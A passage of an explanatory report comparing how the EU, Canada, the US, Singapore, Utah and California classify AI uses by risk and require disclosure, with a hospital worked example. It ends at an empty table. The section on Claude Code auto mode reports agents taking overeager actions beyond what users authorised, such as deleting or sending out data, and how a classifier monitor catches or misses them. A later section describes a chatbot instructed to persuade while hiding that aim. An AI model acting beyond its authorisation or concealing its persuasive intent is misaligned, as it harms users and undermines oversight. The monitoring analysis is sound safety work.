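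| Preparing for an assessment | Pointing an official to the relevant law | Recommending a decision in a particular case |

The difference in the last row can be slight in practice. An assistant that shows a benefits officer the rules on housing support may be exempt. If it adds that a particular applicant appears not to qualify, it is evaluating the case and remains high-risk, even though the officer still makes the decision.

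A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling. A customs system that assesses goods by their route and description does not profile people, because it evaluates consignments. A system that looks for unusual hiring decisions loses the exemption if it also evaluates the recruiters who made them. The hospital's ranking tool could not be exempt either, because it evaluates each patient's health.

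The exemption's weak point is that providers judge for themselves whether their systems qualify. The European Commission does not ask them to assess risk beyond the four conditions, and accepts that a system meeting one of them may still pose some risks. A provider that claims the exemption must write down its reasoning, register the system in an EU database and show the reasoning to national authorities on request. The 2026 amendment shortened the registration form but kept the register. These duties create a record, but a mistaken claim may stand until an authority examines it. Osborne Clarke, however, expects difficulty for some companies because the exemption may turn out narrower than many providers anticipate.

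The guidelines do not settle such disputes because they are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission also missed the deadline of 2 February 2026 that Article 6(5) set for issuing them. It published the draft on 19 May and took comments until 23 July.

### The high-risk timetable and the dispute over the delay

The Act sets largely the same requirements for high-risk systems in every area. The provider must manage risks, use data of adequate quality, prepare technical documentation, design the system so that people can oversee it (Article 14), protect it against attack and monitor it after sale. Smaller companies may use simpler paperwork, and the strength of oversight can vary with the risk. But the Act doesn't divide the high-risk category into levels, so the same core rules apply to software that grades exams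 and software that assesses asylum claims.

None of these requirements applies yet. The 2026 amendment postponed them by 16 months for the uses listed in Annex III and by 12 months for products.

| Date | Rules that begin to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act's other rules, including disclosure to people dealing with AI |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images |
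| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for products under Annex I |

Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules take effect will have to comply only if their design changes significantly after that date. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union extended this exemption to every unit of the same type and model. A company that sells its first copy of a recruitment program in November 2027 could therefore keep selling unchanged copies to private employers without meeting the high-risk requirements. Companies that frequently update their software will lose the exemption sooner. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030 even if the systems have not changed.

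The official reason for the delay is that companies could not have complied sensibly in time. Under the Act, a system built to the EU's harmonised standards is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. Without those standards, each provider has to work out for itself what counts as adequate risk management, for example. According to the European Parliament, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Many of the national authorities meant to enforce the rules were not set up in time either.

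Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, accepts that the Act has a problem but thinks the amendment failed to fix it. Raposo argues that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and only give Brussels more time.

The amendment's text largely supports this description for the uses in Annex III. It leaves the list and the conditions for exemption unchanged and barely alters the core requirements. It changes more for products. It narrows the definition of a safety component, changes the rules for machinery, and requires the Commission to specify by August 2027 where other safety laws already give equal protection, so that those laws can apply in place of parts of the AI Act. These changes could spare manufacturers real work.

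The remaining burdens may not be a flaw. Someone who thinks the requirements are justified would object to the delay, because an applicant whom a hiring system wrongly rejects before December 2027 cannot rely on those requirements. The delay also doesn't guarantee that companies will be ready. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published the quality management standard for high-risk systems and were still developing the others.

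### Canada's four impact levels

Canada's federal government has a scheme with more steps that covers far fewer uses. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to systems that federal departments use to make administrative decisions, meaning those that affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. It does not cover private companies or certain federal bodies, including the tax agency.

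Within those limits, the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes any automation that replaces or assists an official's judgment, whether or not it uses AI. Systems that summarise an applicant's file for an officer or recommend approval or refusal are in scope. As in the EU, having an officer make the final decision does not exempt a system. Clerical tasks, such as checking that an applicant has filled in every mandatory field, are out of scope, as are chatbots that direct people to government websites.

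The EU and Canadian schemes treat some preparatory work differently. An EU provider may be able to claim an exemption for a tool that only supplies general information to an official. In Canada, a system that provides information to an officer during a decision can be in scope, but it may be assigned a low level with few duties. Including borderline systems is less burdensome when the levels are graded in this way.

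#### How a system gets its level

Before using an automated decision system, a Canadian government department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) describes the assessment as an online questionnaire with weighted questions about the system's design, algorithm and data, and about the type of decision and its likely impact. The answers produce a score that determines the impact level, from I (little impact) to IV (very high impact). The department must review the assessment on a schedule and update it when the system's functions or scope change.

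A score lets the department consider details that a list leaves out, but it also combines different kinds of information. A system might gain points because its decisions are hard to reverse, but few for its simple algorithm and well-documented data. Whether it reaches Level III depends partly on the weights, which are judgments about how much each consideration should matter.

The table shows how the main duties increase with risk. It follows the version in force in November 2024, when the government drafted amendments.

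| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact | Little or none | Moderate | High | Very high |
| Typical effects | Reversible and brief | Probably reversible and short-term | Hard to reverse and ongoing | Irreversible and perpetual |
| Notice | None | Plain-language notice wherever people use the service | The same, plus published documentation on the system | As for Level III |
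| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Staff training | None | Documentation on how the system works | Documentation and completed courses | Documentation, recurring courses and proof of completion |
| Human involvement | System may decide alone | System may decide alone | People can intervene at set points, and a person makes the final decision | As for Level III |
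| Approval to operate | No special approval | No special approval | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board |

The duty to explain decisions also grows with risk. At the lowest level, the department need only publish a general explanation of common results. At higher levels, it must give each person an explanation with any decision that denies them a benefit or service or takes regulatory action against them.

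Whatever the level, departments must test their data and models for bias, monitor results, tell people how to challenge a decision and report publicly on how well the system works. A person affected by a Level I decision can therefore contest it, even though no one has to tell them beforehand that a machine will make it. This arrangement resembles the "baseline plus" system that one commenter proposed to NTIA.

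#### Checks on the score

A low score saves departments work, so they have a reason to prefer one. Peer review is the main check on this. The reviewers must be qualified experts, normally with at least five years' experience, and must disclose conflicts of interest. They first compare the department's answers with the evidence and confirm the level. If they find discrepancies that would change the assessment, they should pause the review until the department has addressed them.

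Level I systems do not need peer review, so a department that scores its own system at Level I does not have to show its answers to an expert. If an understated answer lowers a system from Level II to Level I, the system also skips the review that might have caught the mistake. The department must still publish its assessment, so journalists or affected people could spot the error, but only if they know enough about the system to doubt the answers.

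The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) would require departments to record complaints, unexpected effects and every time a person overrides a system once it is in use, and to use these records to correct problems. The draft would also require a senior official to approve a summary of how the system meets the directive and send it to the Treasury Board Secretariat before the system is used.

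Override records would help show whether the human decision-maker at Levels III and IV makes a difference. To calculate the share of errors that officials catch, the department would also need to know how many recommendations were wrong, because an official who overrides 2% of recommendations could be catching nearly every error or missing most of them.

### The United States and Singapore

The US federal government has used a single upper risk tier for its own agencies' uses of AI. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, calls a use "high-impact" when the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a significant effect on rights or safety. It also lists purposes that agencies should presume to be high-impact.

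For these uses, the memorandum as issued required agencies to test the system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, train the people who run it, provide human oversight and give affected people a way to appeal. An agency that could not meet these minimum practices had to stop the use unless its chief AI officer granted a waiver. The phrase "principal basis" makes this category narrower than Canada's scope. A tool that contributes one minor piece of information to an official's decision might need an assessment in Canada without being high-impact in the United States.

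The 2020 edition of Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework is voluntary guidance that offers companies a matrix of the severity and probability of harm to help them choose how far people should be involved in a decision. People may approve each decision, supervise the system and take over when necessary, or let it act alone. The matrix ties the assessment to this one safeguard, whereas a risk level in the EU or Canada triggers a set of safeguards. It also has the usual weaknesses of risk matrices.

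### Lists or scores, few tiers or many

| | EU AI Act | Canada's directive | US memorandum | Singapore's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Companies and public bodies | Federal departments | Federal agencies | Companies, voluntarily |
| Who classifies | Mainly the provider, before sale | The department using the system | The agency using the system | The company using the system |
| Method | List of uses and product rules | Weighted questionnaire | Definition and list of presumed uses | Severity and probability matrix |
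| What follows | Four levels, with largely uniform duties for high-risk systems | Four levels with graded duties | Minimum practices for high-impact uses | A choice of human role |

A list is easier to apply in advance, which is a considerable advantage for a law that covers thousands of unrelated companies. A company that plans to sell recruitment software can find its product in Annex III before writing any code, and customers and regulators can look it up too. The company does not have to estimate how likely an error is, which is often impossible before anyone has used the system.

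Annex III of the EU AI Act groups high-risk uses by subject, but the stakes vary within each subject. A harmful use missing from the list stays outside the high-risk level until the European Commission adds it, which the Act allows only under certain conditions. The Commission must review the list every year, but a new use can harm people before a review leads to any change.

A questionnaire works better for unfamiliar uses because its questions cover effects, such as reversibility, that are relevant to any decision. But it depends on honest answers, and its thresholds can also separate two almost identical systems. Canada can manage this partly because one central body runs the scheme for fewer than a hundred institutions. If every company in the EU scored its own systems, regulators would have far more answers to check.

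The argument for more tiers is that providers and departments gain less by avoiding the next one. Under the EU Act, a provider that successfully claims the Article 6(3) exemption avoids almost all the high-risk requirements, so it has a reason to make even a doubtful claim. Training requirements under Canada's directive rise in four steps, so a department gains less by arguing for a classification one level lower. But more tiers also create more boundaries to dispute, and the extra precision is useful only if the assessment can reliably distinguish a Level II system from a Level III one.

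Canada's directive lets a system decide every case alone at Level II but requires a person to make every final decision at Level III. It sets no intermediate requirement, such as having a person check all refusals or a random sample of decisions. For moderate stakes, partial review may be the best choice because it can catch the most harmful errors without using up staff time on cases where a mistake would do little harm.

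## How an operator assigns a task or an action to a tier

### What to classify

An operator can assign a tier to a whole AI system, to one use of it, to a single conversation or to a single action. The hospital runs one language model for three jobs. If it assigned one tier to the whole model, it would have to oversee parking notices as closely as emergency rankings, or oversee the rankings too loosely. EU law avoids this by classifying a system by its intended purpose, and Canada's directive does so by assessing the decision that the system helps to make.

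A single use, such as handling patients' messages, can still be too broad for one tier, because the messages range from questions about parking to descriptions of chest pain. An AI agent's actions vary even more, because the agent may read a file in one step and delete a database in the next.

| Unit | Example | When the operator assigns the tier | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole system | The language model | At purchase | Mixes trivial and dangerous uses |
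| Use | Answering patients' messages | Before launch | Overlooks the rare dangerous message |
| Conversation | One exchange about chest pain | When the message arrives | Software has to recognise the danger |
| Action | Cancelling one appointment | Just before it happens | Can miss harm that builds up over many steps |

Classifying each conversation or action matches the tier to the stakes more closely than classifying a whole use, but it is harder to do well. A hospital manager can spend a week assessing a use and consult a lawyer, but nobody can do that for thousands of messages a day, so software has to sort them, and it makes errors. A sensible compromise is to classify the use first, and to sort conversations or actions within it only if their stakes differ widely and software can tell them apart.

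### The hospital's jobs under the EU test

Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, turned the EU test into an online questionnaire. The user first confirms that the Act applies and that the software counts as an AI system. The next questions cover banned practices, product safety laws, the uses listed in Annex III, and the exemption for minor tasks. The last questions cover transparency duties, which can apply regardless of the earlier answers.

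**Drafting notices** does not involve a banned practice or a medical product, so the operator's first judgment is whether the task falls under employment, one of the areas in Annex III. If a manager sets the rota and the model only puts it into words, the model is not managing anyone. The use could become high-risk if office staff start asking the model who should work nights, based on attendance records.

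The hospital can reasonably label the drafting tool "minimal-risk", although literal answers to the transparency questions would make it limited-risk because it interacts directly with a person and generates text. The duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI does not apply when this is obvious, and the office worker who opened the program already knows. The supplier may still have to mark the text as machine-generated.

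**Answering patients' messages.** The tool is limited-risk if it only gives general information, but small additions could change that. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission classifies chatbots as high-risk if they trigger emergency medical services or assess how urgently someone in a mental health crisis needs help, but it does not classify appointment scheduling as high-risk. The Commission also considers a public authority's system that invites people to cancer screening high-risk if it evaluates whether they are eligible, but not a system that only identifies people who need preventive care.

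The hospital's tool would be safer if it sorted messages by urgency and sent the most urgent to a nurse, but that function resembles emergency triage and might make the tool high-risk. A filter that forwards every message mentioning a symptom, without ranking them, has a stronger case for staying out of the high-risk category. The Commission's closest example is a program that transcribes emergency calls and picks out keywords but does not evaluate the calls. The hospital should not drop the sorting function merely to keep a lower classification, since a patient with chest pain needs a quick answer whatever the tool's legal status.

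**Ranking emergency patients.** The judgment here affects the legal route but probably not the risk level. A ranking tool that makes a clinical assessment may be a medical device, and would be high-risk through the product route if an outside body had to assess it. Otherwise, it is high-risk under Annex III, where the Commission gives almost exactly this example. The product rules take effect eight months after the Annex III rules, so the route also affects when the tool must comply.

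The result depends on whether the system ranks people. A display that showed emergency crews casualties' locations and temperatures, without evaluating them, could qualify for the exemption. A program that estimates patients' healing time to help plan hospital beds is not on the list.

### The same jobs under the Canadian test

Canada's directive does not bind the hospital because the hospital is not a federal department. A federal health service doing the same three jobs would first ask whether each one supports an administrative decision. The notices do not, and neither do the messages if they only provide information. The messages might if a reply determined whether someone could get a service. The ranking helps a nurse decide who receives treatment first, which affects patients' interests, though a lawyer could argue that this is a clinical decision rather than an administrative one.

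If the directive did cover the ranking tool, the service would have to score it with the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which has 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points. The scores in the last column are invented for illustration.

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum score | Ranking tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 8 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 6 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 5 |
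| Decision | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 45 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 20 |
| **Total** | **65** | **169** | **92** |

The total is 54% of the maximum, which puts the tool at Level III (51% to 75%). Another 41 questions cover measures that reduce risk, such as consulting the people affected, checking data quality and keeping audit trails. A project that earns at least 80% of the points for these measures has its risk score cut by 15%. That would lower the ranking tool's score from 92 points to about 78, or 46% of the maximum, which is Level II. The directive requires a person to make the final decision at Level III but not at Level II, so scoring well on these measures could remove the requirement that a nurse make the final decision.

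There is a case for the deduction, because it gives departments a reason to adopt such measures, which can make a system safer. But the deduction is the same whichever measures earned the points, even if they include some, like consulting patients, that do not make a wrong ranking less deadly.

Adding up the area scores causes a similar problem. A system with the maximum scores for both impact and decision, and none elsewhere, would have 60 points, or 36%, which puts it in Level II. A system with serious consequences therefore cannot reach Level III unless it also scores points in other areas, such as data or design. Data can contribute slightly more points than impact.

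The Government of Canada also tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, because a department gets no credit for a measure it cannot confirm. But when the questions are about risk, a department that knows little about its system could end up with a lower level than one that has investigated its own.

### A procedure for operators

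Many uses face few requirements under the legal tests, so an operator also needs its own method. The procedure below uses three tiers, and the worst component of the stakes determines the minimum tier.

1. **Describe the use.** Write down what goes into the system, what comes out, who uses it, whom it affects and what it can do without a person. State which uses are off limits.
2. **Screen for banned and listed uses.** Stop if the law bans the use. If the law sets requirements for it, later steps can add to them but not remove them.
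3. **Rate each component of the stakes.** Consider the worst error that could plausibly go through, and rate every component low, medium or high.
4. **Set the minimum tier.** Use the highest rating, without averaging it with the others.
5. **Attach the safeguards.** Apply the fixed set for that tier, then estimate the residual loss. If it is too high, strengthen the safeguards, limit what the system can do or abandon the use.
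6. **Record the reasons.** Include the evidence for each rating and the name of the person who approved it.
7. **Name the triggers for a new review.** Set a date as well, in case none of them occurs.

The description in the first step affects every later step. Schnitzer and colleagues found that people were more confident in their answers when they had a clear account of the system's purpose, functions and setting. People whose systems had many functions or were still in development often struggled.

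The operator needs written definitions for the third step, or managers will interpret "high" differently. In this example, a real loss is anything worse than annoyance or a trivial cost.

| Component | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Annoyance or a trivial cost | Temporary illness or a substantial bill | Death, lasting injury, or loss of a home or liberty |
| People reached | A few people, or many with trivial effects | Dozens suffer a real loss | Thousands suffer a real loss |
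| Reversibility | A correction puts it right | Repair takes effort or compensation | Nobody can repair a real loss |
| Who bears the harm | Mainly the operator | People who can easily object | People who suffer a real loss and cannot object |
| How soon someone would notice | Within hours | Within weeks | Perhaps never, while real losses continue |

Routine notices rate low on every row. But a notice with the wrong phone number for the cardiac arrest team could lead to a death, so the hospital must either exclude clinical notices from the use or classify them separately. Answering messages rates high because a reply could persuade someone with a serious symptom to stay at home. The hospital could apply the high tier to every message, or split the use and reserve the low tier for questions about parking.

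| Job | EU level | Canadian result | Hospital's own tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices | Minimal | Outside the directive | Low, with clinical notices excluded |
| Messages | Limited, or high if the tool sorts emergencies | Outside, if it only gives information | High for symptoms, low for parking |
| Ranking | High | Level III, or Level II after the deduction | High |

The messages show why the hospital needs its own tier. The law may require little more than telling patients they are dealing with AI, but a wrong reply about a symptom could do as much harm as a wrong ranking.

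Using the worst rating prevents a good score on one component from hiding a disastrous one on another. However, one overly cautious rating can decide the result, and too many high ratings would overload reviewers. The rule also ignores how often errors happen, which the operator considers in the fifth step, when estimating the residual loss. An operator with too many high-tier uses can also reduce the stakes, for example by letting a tool draft messages but not send them.

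The opposite problem occurs when a use has several medium ratings that together amount to a more serious risk. The highest rating sets only the minimum tier, so the operator can still choose a higher one.

#### Records and new reviews

A short record is enough if it explains why the tier is not higher. The European Commission expects providers that claim the exemption for minor tasks to document the system's purpose, why it is on the high-risk list, which condition for exemption it meets and why it does not profile people. It encourages operators buying such a system to check the provider's claim in the EU database. The hospital could cover the same four points for any use that it rates lower than the subject might suggest.

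Canadian departments complete the assessment at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into production, because the finished system may differ from the plan. The Government of Canada suggests scheduling later reviews more often for systems that handle many cases, affect many people, work in fast-changing conditions or have a Level III or IV rating.

The hospital could add its own triggers, such as a new version of the model, access to another database, a new group of patients, or permission to act without approval. An incident should also prompt a review. Under the EU Act, an operator that substantially modifies a high-risk system can take on the provider's legal duties.

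### Assigning tiers while an agent works

The procedure above works for a use that someone can describe in advance. But an agent chooses its actions as it goes, so software has to assign each action to a tier just before the agent takes it. Auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for programming, is a detailed public example of this.

By default, Claude Code asks for approval before it changes a file or runs a command. Frequent requests are tiresome, and some users switched them off altogether. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the announcement from March 2026, presents the new mode as a middle course between those two settings. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers:

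- **Actions that change nothing.** Reading and searching files needs no check. Users can add other actions that they always want to allow.
- **Edits inside the project.** These also go ahead, because programmers can inspect them through version control, which keeps a record of changes.
- **Everything else.** A classifier, here a second AI model, checks the action first. This tier includes most commands, requests to websites, changes to files outside the project and the creation of further agents.

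The first two tiers depend on what an action can affect and whether someone can review it afterwards, so the system can assign actions to them using simple rules. The third tier needs judgment. The classifier has more than twenty default rules for blocking actions such as destroying data, sending it outside the organisation, weakening security and interfering with other people's work. Users can change the rules and specify which services they trust.

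The classifier also has to decide whether the user authorised the action. It reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot lead it to a bad decision. It treats chained commands as one action, much as the European Commission assesses the linked parts of a system together.

#### The two stages

In the first stage, the classifier gives an immediate yes or no and is instructed to block the action if in doubt. Actions that pass go ahead. If the first stage flags an action, the second stage reasons step by step about the same information and either confirms the block or releases the action.

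Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work, 52 real cases in which the agent went beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only the actions the first has flagged, so it can reduce false alarms but cannot catch anything the first stage missed. It can also add misses by releasing actions that were rightly flagged. Judging by the figures, it released about 95% of the harmless actions that reached it and about 11% of the overeager ones.

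In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" some work, and the classifier might treat this as permission to overwrite its history. Assigning a tier to an action is harder than assigning one to a use, partly because the same command may be fine for one user and disastrous for another.

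The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it rests on only 52 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged later, so it leaves out any dangerous action that nobody noticed. The figures date from the launch, when the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and a newer model could perform differently.

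#### When the system falls back to a person

When the system blocks an action, it tells the agent why and instructs it to look for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, the system stops the agent and asks the user. If the agent is running without a user to ask, the system ends the session.

This limit helps explain why Anthropic accepted more misses. If the first stage worked alone and blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, the agent would reach 20 false blocks after about 235 actions on average. At 0.4%, it would take about 5,000 actions. Users interrupted constantly might go back to running the agent with no checks, and then nothing would block dangerous actions. Anthropic says auto mode is better than no checks but should not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

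The hospital might reasonably make the opposite choice for patients' messages. Suppose 1,000 messages arrive each day, 20 of them urgent, and a two-stage filter decides which ones a nurse reads. If the filter had the same error rates as auto mode, the second stage would save the nurse from reading about 79 harmless messages a day but miss two more urgent ones. Leaving two seriously ill patients without an answer is far worse than having a nurse read 79 short messages, so the hospital should use the first stage alone.

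### How reliably people assign tiers

An operator may choose the wrong tier out of confusion or self-interest. In 2023, appliedAI, a German AI initiative, reviewed 106 business systems against the draft EU AI Act and left about 40% unclassified because the rules were unclear. Lawmakers have since changed the text, and the European Commission has published draft guidelines with many examples, so that figure may no longer hold.

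Schnitzer and colleagues provide newer evidence from 78 employees of a large industrial company. They watched 11 classify AI systems from their own work, while the other 67 used the questionnaire alone. Of those 67, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine named the question about whether another EU law covered the product and required an outside assessment. Answering that question can take detailed knowledge of about 20 laws.

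The researchers saw several people misclassify their systems, and not always because they wanted a lower tier. Some answered the question about banned practices by imagining how someone might misuse the system, although the European Commission distinguishes foreseeable misuse from intended purpose. This could make a permitted system look banned. The term "safety component" caused a different problem because it has another meaning in EU machinery law. An engineer who knew the older definition could apply it without noticing the mistake.

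Participants rated access to an expert as the most helpful form of support, but only 9% of the 67 opened the expert's contact details. Someone who misreads a question without noticing has no reason to ask for help. More participants used definitions and worked examples, and the draft guidelines now supply many of both. The study took place before the Commission published those guidelines and did not measure how many classifications were correct.

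Other studies give only indirect evidence about consistency. In *Good Intentions, Risky Inventions* (2024), two researchers classified 138 possible uses of AI in phones and wearable devices, and a language model gave the same answer for 85% of them. *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026) tested automatic classification of written scenarios. The software found 88% of the high-risk scenarios, and 82% of its high-risk labels were correct. The boundary between limited and minimal risk was less clear, which may be partly because the benchmark defined limited risk by closeness to critical areas, whereas under the Act that level depends on transparency duties.

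*From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) had four people sort the Act's 87 requirements for high-risk systems into categories. Agreement between pairs ranged from 0.46 to 0.83, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They agreed most about duties to produce documents and least about which requirements dealt with risks specific to AI. Sorting requirements differs from classifying systems, but the results suggest that people with similar training can read the same legal text differently.

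#### Reasons to choose a low tier

An operator that gives its own system a low tier saves money and can start using it sooner. The person who classifies the system may also be responsible for launching it on time. Users of agents face a similar but smaller temptation. Anthropic reports that many users had approved broad classes of commands in advance for convenience, including some that would let the agent run almost any code. Auto mode suspends the broadest of these approvals, because otherwise the classifier would never check the commands that could do the most damage.

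Penalties give companies some reason to be honest. Under the EU Act, national authorities can re-examine a provider's classification and fine a provider that chose a low one to avoid the high-risk rules. But an authority has to find the system first, and it may struggle to tell a dishonest classification from a mistaken one.

Operators can reduce both kinds of error by treating an unknown answer as high until someone finds out, and by having a second person rate each use without seeing the first rating. If the two ratings differ, the operator uses the higher tier. If each person underrates 10% of high-stakes uses and their mistakes are independent, both will underrate the same use only 1% of the time. Two lawyers who learned the same definition may make the same mistake, so the hospital would do better to pair a lawyer with a triage nurse. Taking the higher tier also increases overrating.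 If each person independently overrates 10% of low-stakes uses, the hospital will put 19% of those uses in too high a tier.

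## Telling people that they are dealing with AI

After assigning a tier, an operator has to choose safeguards for it, and identity disclosure is usually the cheapest. The hospital might display "You are chatting with an AI system, not a person" above its message box. A warning would add, for instance, that the system can miss signs of serious illness. Disclosure of purpose would add what the operator wants the system to achieve, such as that the hospital has instructed it to steer patients towards telephone appointments. A patient can know that a chatbot is AI without knowing either of those things.

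People also disclose their own use of AI, for example when a doctor tells a patient that AI drafted a letter. The main legal duties cover systems that talk to people directly, while much of the research on trust is about people who used AI in their work. Results from one setting may not hold in the other.

### Three legal designs

#### The EU's Article 50

Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Its first paragraph requires providers to design any AI system that interacts directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI no later than the first interaction. Other paragraphs require providers to mark AI-generated content in a form that software can read, and operators to label deepfakes and some published text.

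The duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI applies whether or not the system is high-risk, so a chatbot that answers parking questions must identify itself as AI, as must one that discusses symptoms. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), complying with Article 50 does not make a use lawful.

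Whether Article 50(1) requires notice depends on whether the system itself talks to the person. It requires none if a nurse properly reviews each reply and sends it as the patient's main contact. If replies go straight to the patient while a nurse watches, notice is required, because the nurse's ability to step in does not remove the duty. Emergency patients never interact with the ranking tool, so Article 50(1) does not require that they be told about it. They depend on the notice required by Article 26, which is part of the postponed high-risk rules.

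Providers can skip the notice if it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person that they are dealing with AI. The Commission reads this exception as covering only cases where an average member of the likely audience would have almost no doubt. A diagnostic assistant that only trained health professionals can use would qualify, but a helpdesk chatbot would not. A provider also cannot rely on the exception if children, elderly people or people with disabilities may use the system and would find it less obvious that it is AI.

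The Commission also lists notices that are not enough on their own: a clause in the terms and conditions, a vague word such as "assistant", a general statement that a website uses AI, and a technical remark that the system "uses LLMs". One prominent notice before the first interaction is likely to be enough in most cases. In riskier contexts, such as health advice, financial advice and AI companions, providers will probably also need to give users periodic reminders. An AI agent that makes bookings or negotiates for someone should disclose that it is AI and say whom it is acting for.

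The same duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI applies at every level of risk, but its intensity varies. The Commission wants notices to stay proportionate partly because people stop noticing messages that appear everywhere, which it calls "banner blindness".

#### Utah's SB 226

Utah began with a broad rule and then narrowed it. Its 2024 law required everyone in an occupation that needs a state licence or certificate to disclose their use of generative AI at the start of any dealing with a consumer. Senator Kirk Cullimore, who sponsored both the law and its amendment, noted that the original wording covered many businesses that probably weren't using AI in ways that could significantly harm consumers, according to the law firm Davis Polk's commentary *Utah scales back reach of generative AI consumer protection law* (2025).

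The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Amendments* (2025), or SB 226, left two duties. A business that uses generative AI to deal with a consumer must disclose it if the consumer asks, and the question has to be a clear and unambiguous request to know whether the other party is human. People in licensed or certified occupations must also disclose AI without being asked, but only in a "high-risk" interaction. An interaction is high-risk if it involves either of the following:

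- collecting sensitive personal information, such as health, financial or biometric data
- giving personalised recommendations, advice or information that "could reasonably be relied upon to make significant personal decisions", such as medical, legal or financial advice

The state's consumer protection division can add categories. The hospital's messaging tool would probably meet the test once it asked a patient about symptoms, but a licensed electrician's chatbot that only booked visits would not.

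The duty to disclose AI use without being asked depends on who provides the service as well as on the stakes. A software company with no licensed professional behind its chatbot appears to have no such duty under this section, even if users rely on the chatbot for financial decisions. Those users have to ask whether they are dealing with AI, which they have no reason to do if they think the chatbot is a person.

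The law partly makes up for this with a safe harbour. The state cannot take enforcement action over disclosure against a business whose AI clearly identifies itself as AI at the outset and throughout the interaction. A cautious company may therefore disclose everywhere rather than work out which of its conversations are high-risk. Even with disclosure, a business cannot defend itself against consumer protection claims by blaming the AI for what it told people.

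#### California's SB 243

The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), or SB 243, covers only chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. It excludes some video game characters, simple voice assistants, and bots that businesses use only for customer service.

The company must clearly notify users that its chatbot is AI if the chatbot would mislead a reasonable person into thinking it is human. It must always tell users it knows are minors that they are talking to AI. During a continuing interaction, it must also by default remind these minors at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break.

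The California Senate Judiciary Committee described an earlier, stricter version that required a notice at the start of every conversation and every three hours after that, for users of any age. Late amendments removed the repeated notices for adults, among other changes. The bill lost some supporters as a result, according to a later analysis for the California Legislature.

The reasonable-person test leaves companies unsure when they must disclose that users are dealing with AI. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025), another law firm's commentary, suggests that companies may want to disclose even when they think most users already know, because injured users can sue.

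| | EU, Article 50(1) | Utah, SB 226 | California, SB 243 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Provider of the system | Businesses dealing with consumers; people in licensed occupations | Company offering a companion chatbot |
| What triggers a notice | Any direct interaction, unless the AI is obvious | A clear question, or a high-risk interaction in a licensed occupation | A chatbot that would mislead a reasonable person, or a known minor |
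| Reminders | Probably needed in riskier contexts | Not required, but part of the safe harbour | At least every three hours for known minors |
| Main sanction | Fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (lower for small firms) | Fine of up to $2,500 per violation | Damages of at least $1,000 per violation |

### What a label does to a chatbot's influence

According to the Commission, the aims of Article 50 include informed decisions, less over-reliance and trust that matches how trustworthy the system is. An experiment can test whether a notice achieves the last two.

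*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports such an experiment with 1,500 UK adults, run in the last week of July 2026, just before Article 50 began to apply. Each participant rated one of 60 policies on a scale from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. The researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade with facts and evidence and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. Participants read that a campaign promoting the policy was behind the conversation.

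The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups. The first saw an ordinary chat window. The second had to spend at least ten seconds on a page with the EU's "AI generated" badge and a statement that their partner was a chatbot, and a banner repeated this throughout the chat. The third saw the same page, which also gave the position the chatbot would argue for, its instructions to persuade and to conceal the attempt, and a note on its methods. Their banner read "this AI chatbot is instructed to change your opinion". The chatbot's software was not given any information about which group a person was in, so it could not adjust to the disclosure.

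| | No label | AI label | AI label, purpose and instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
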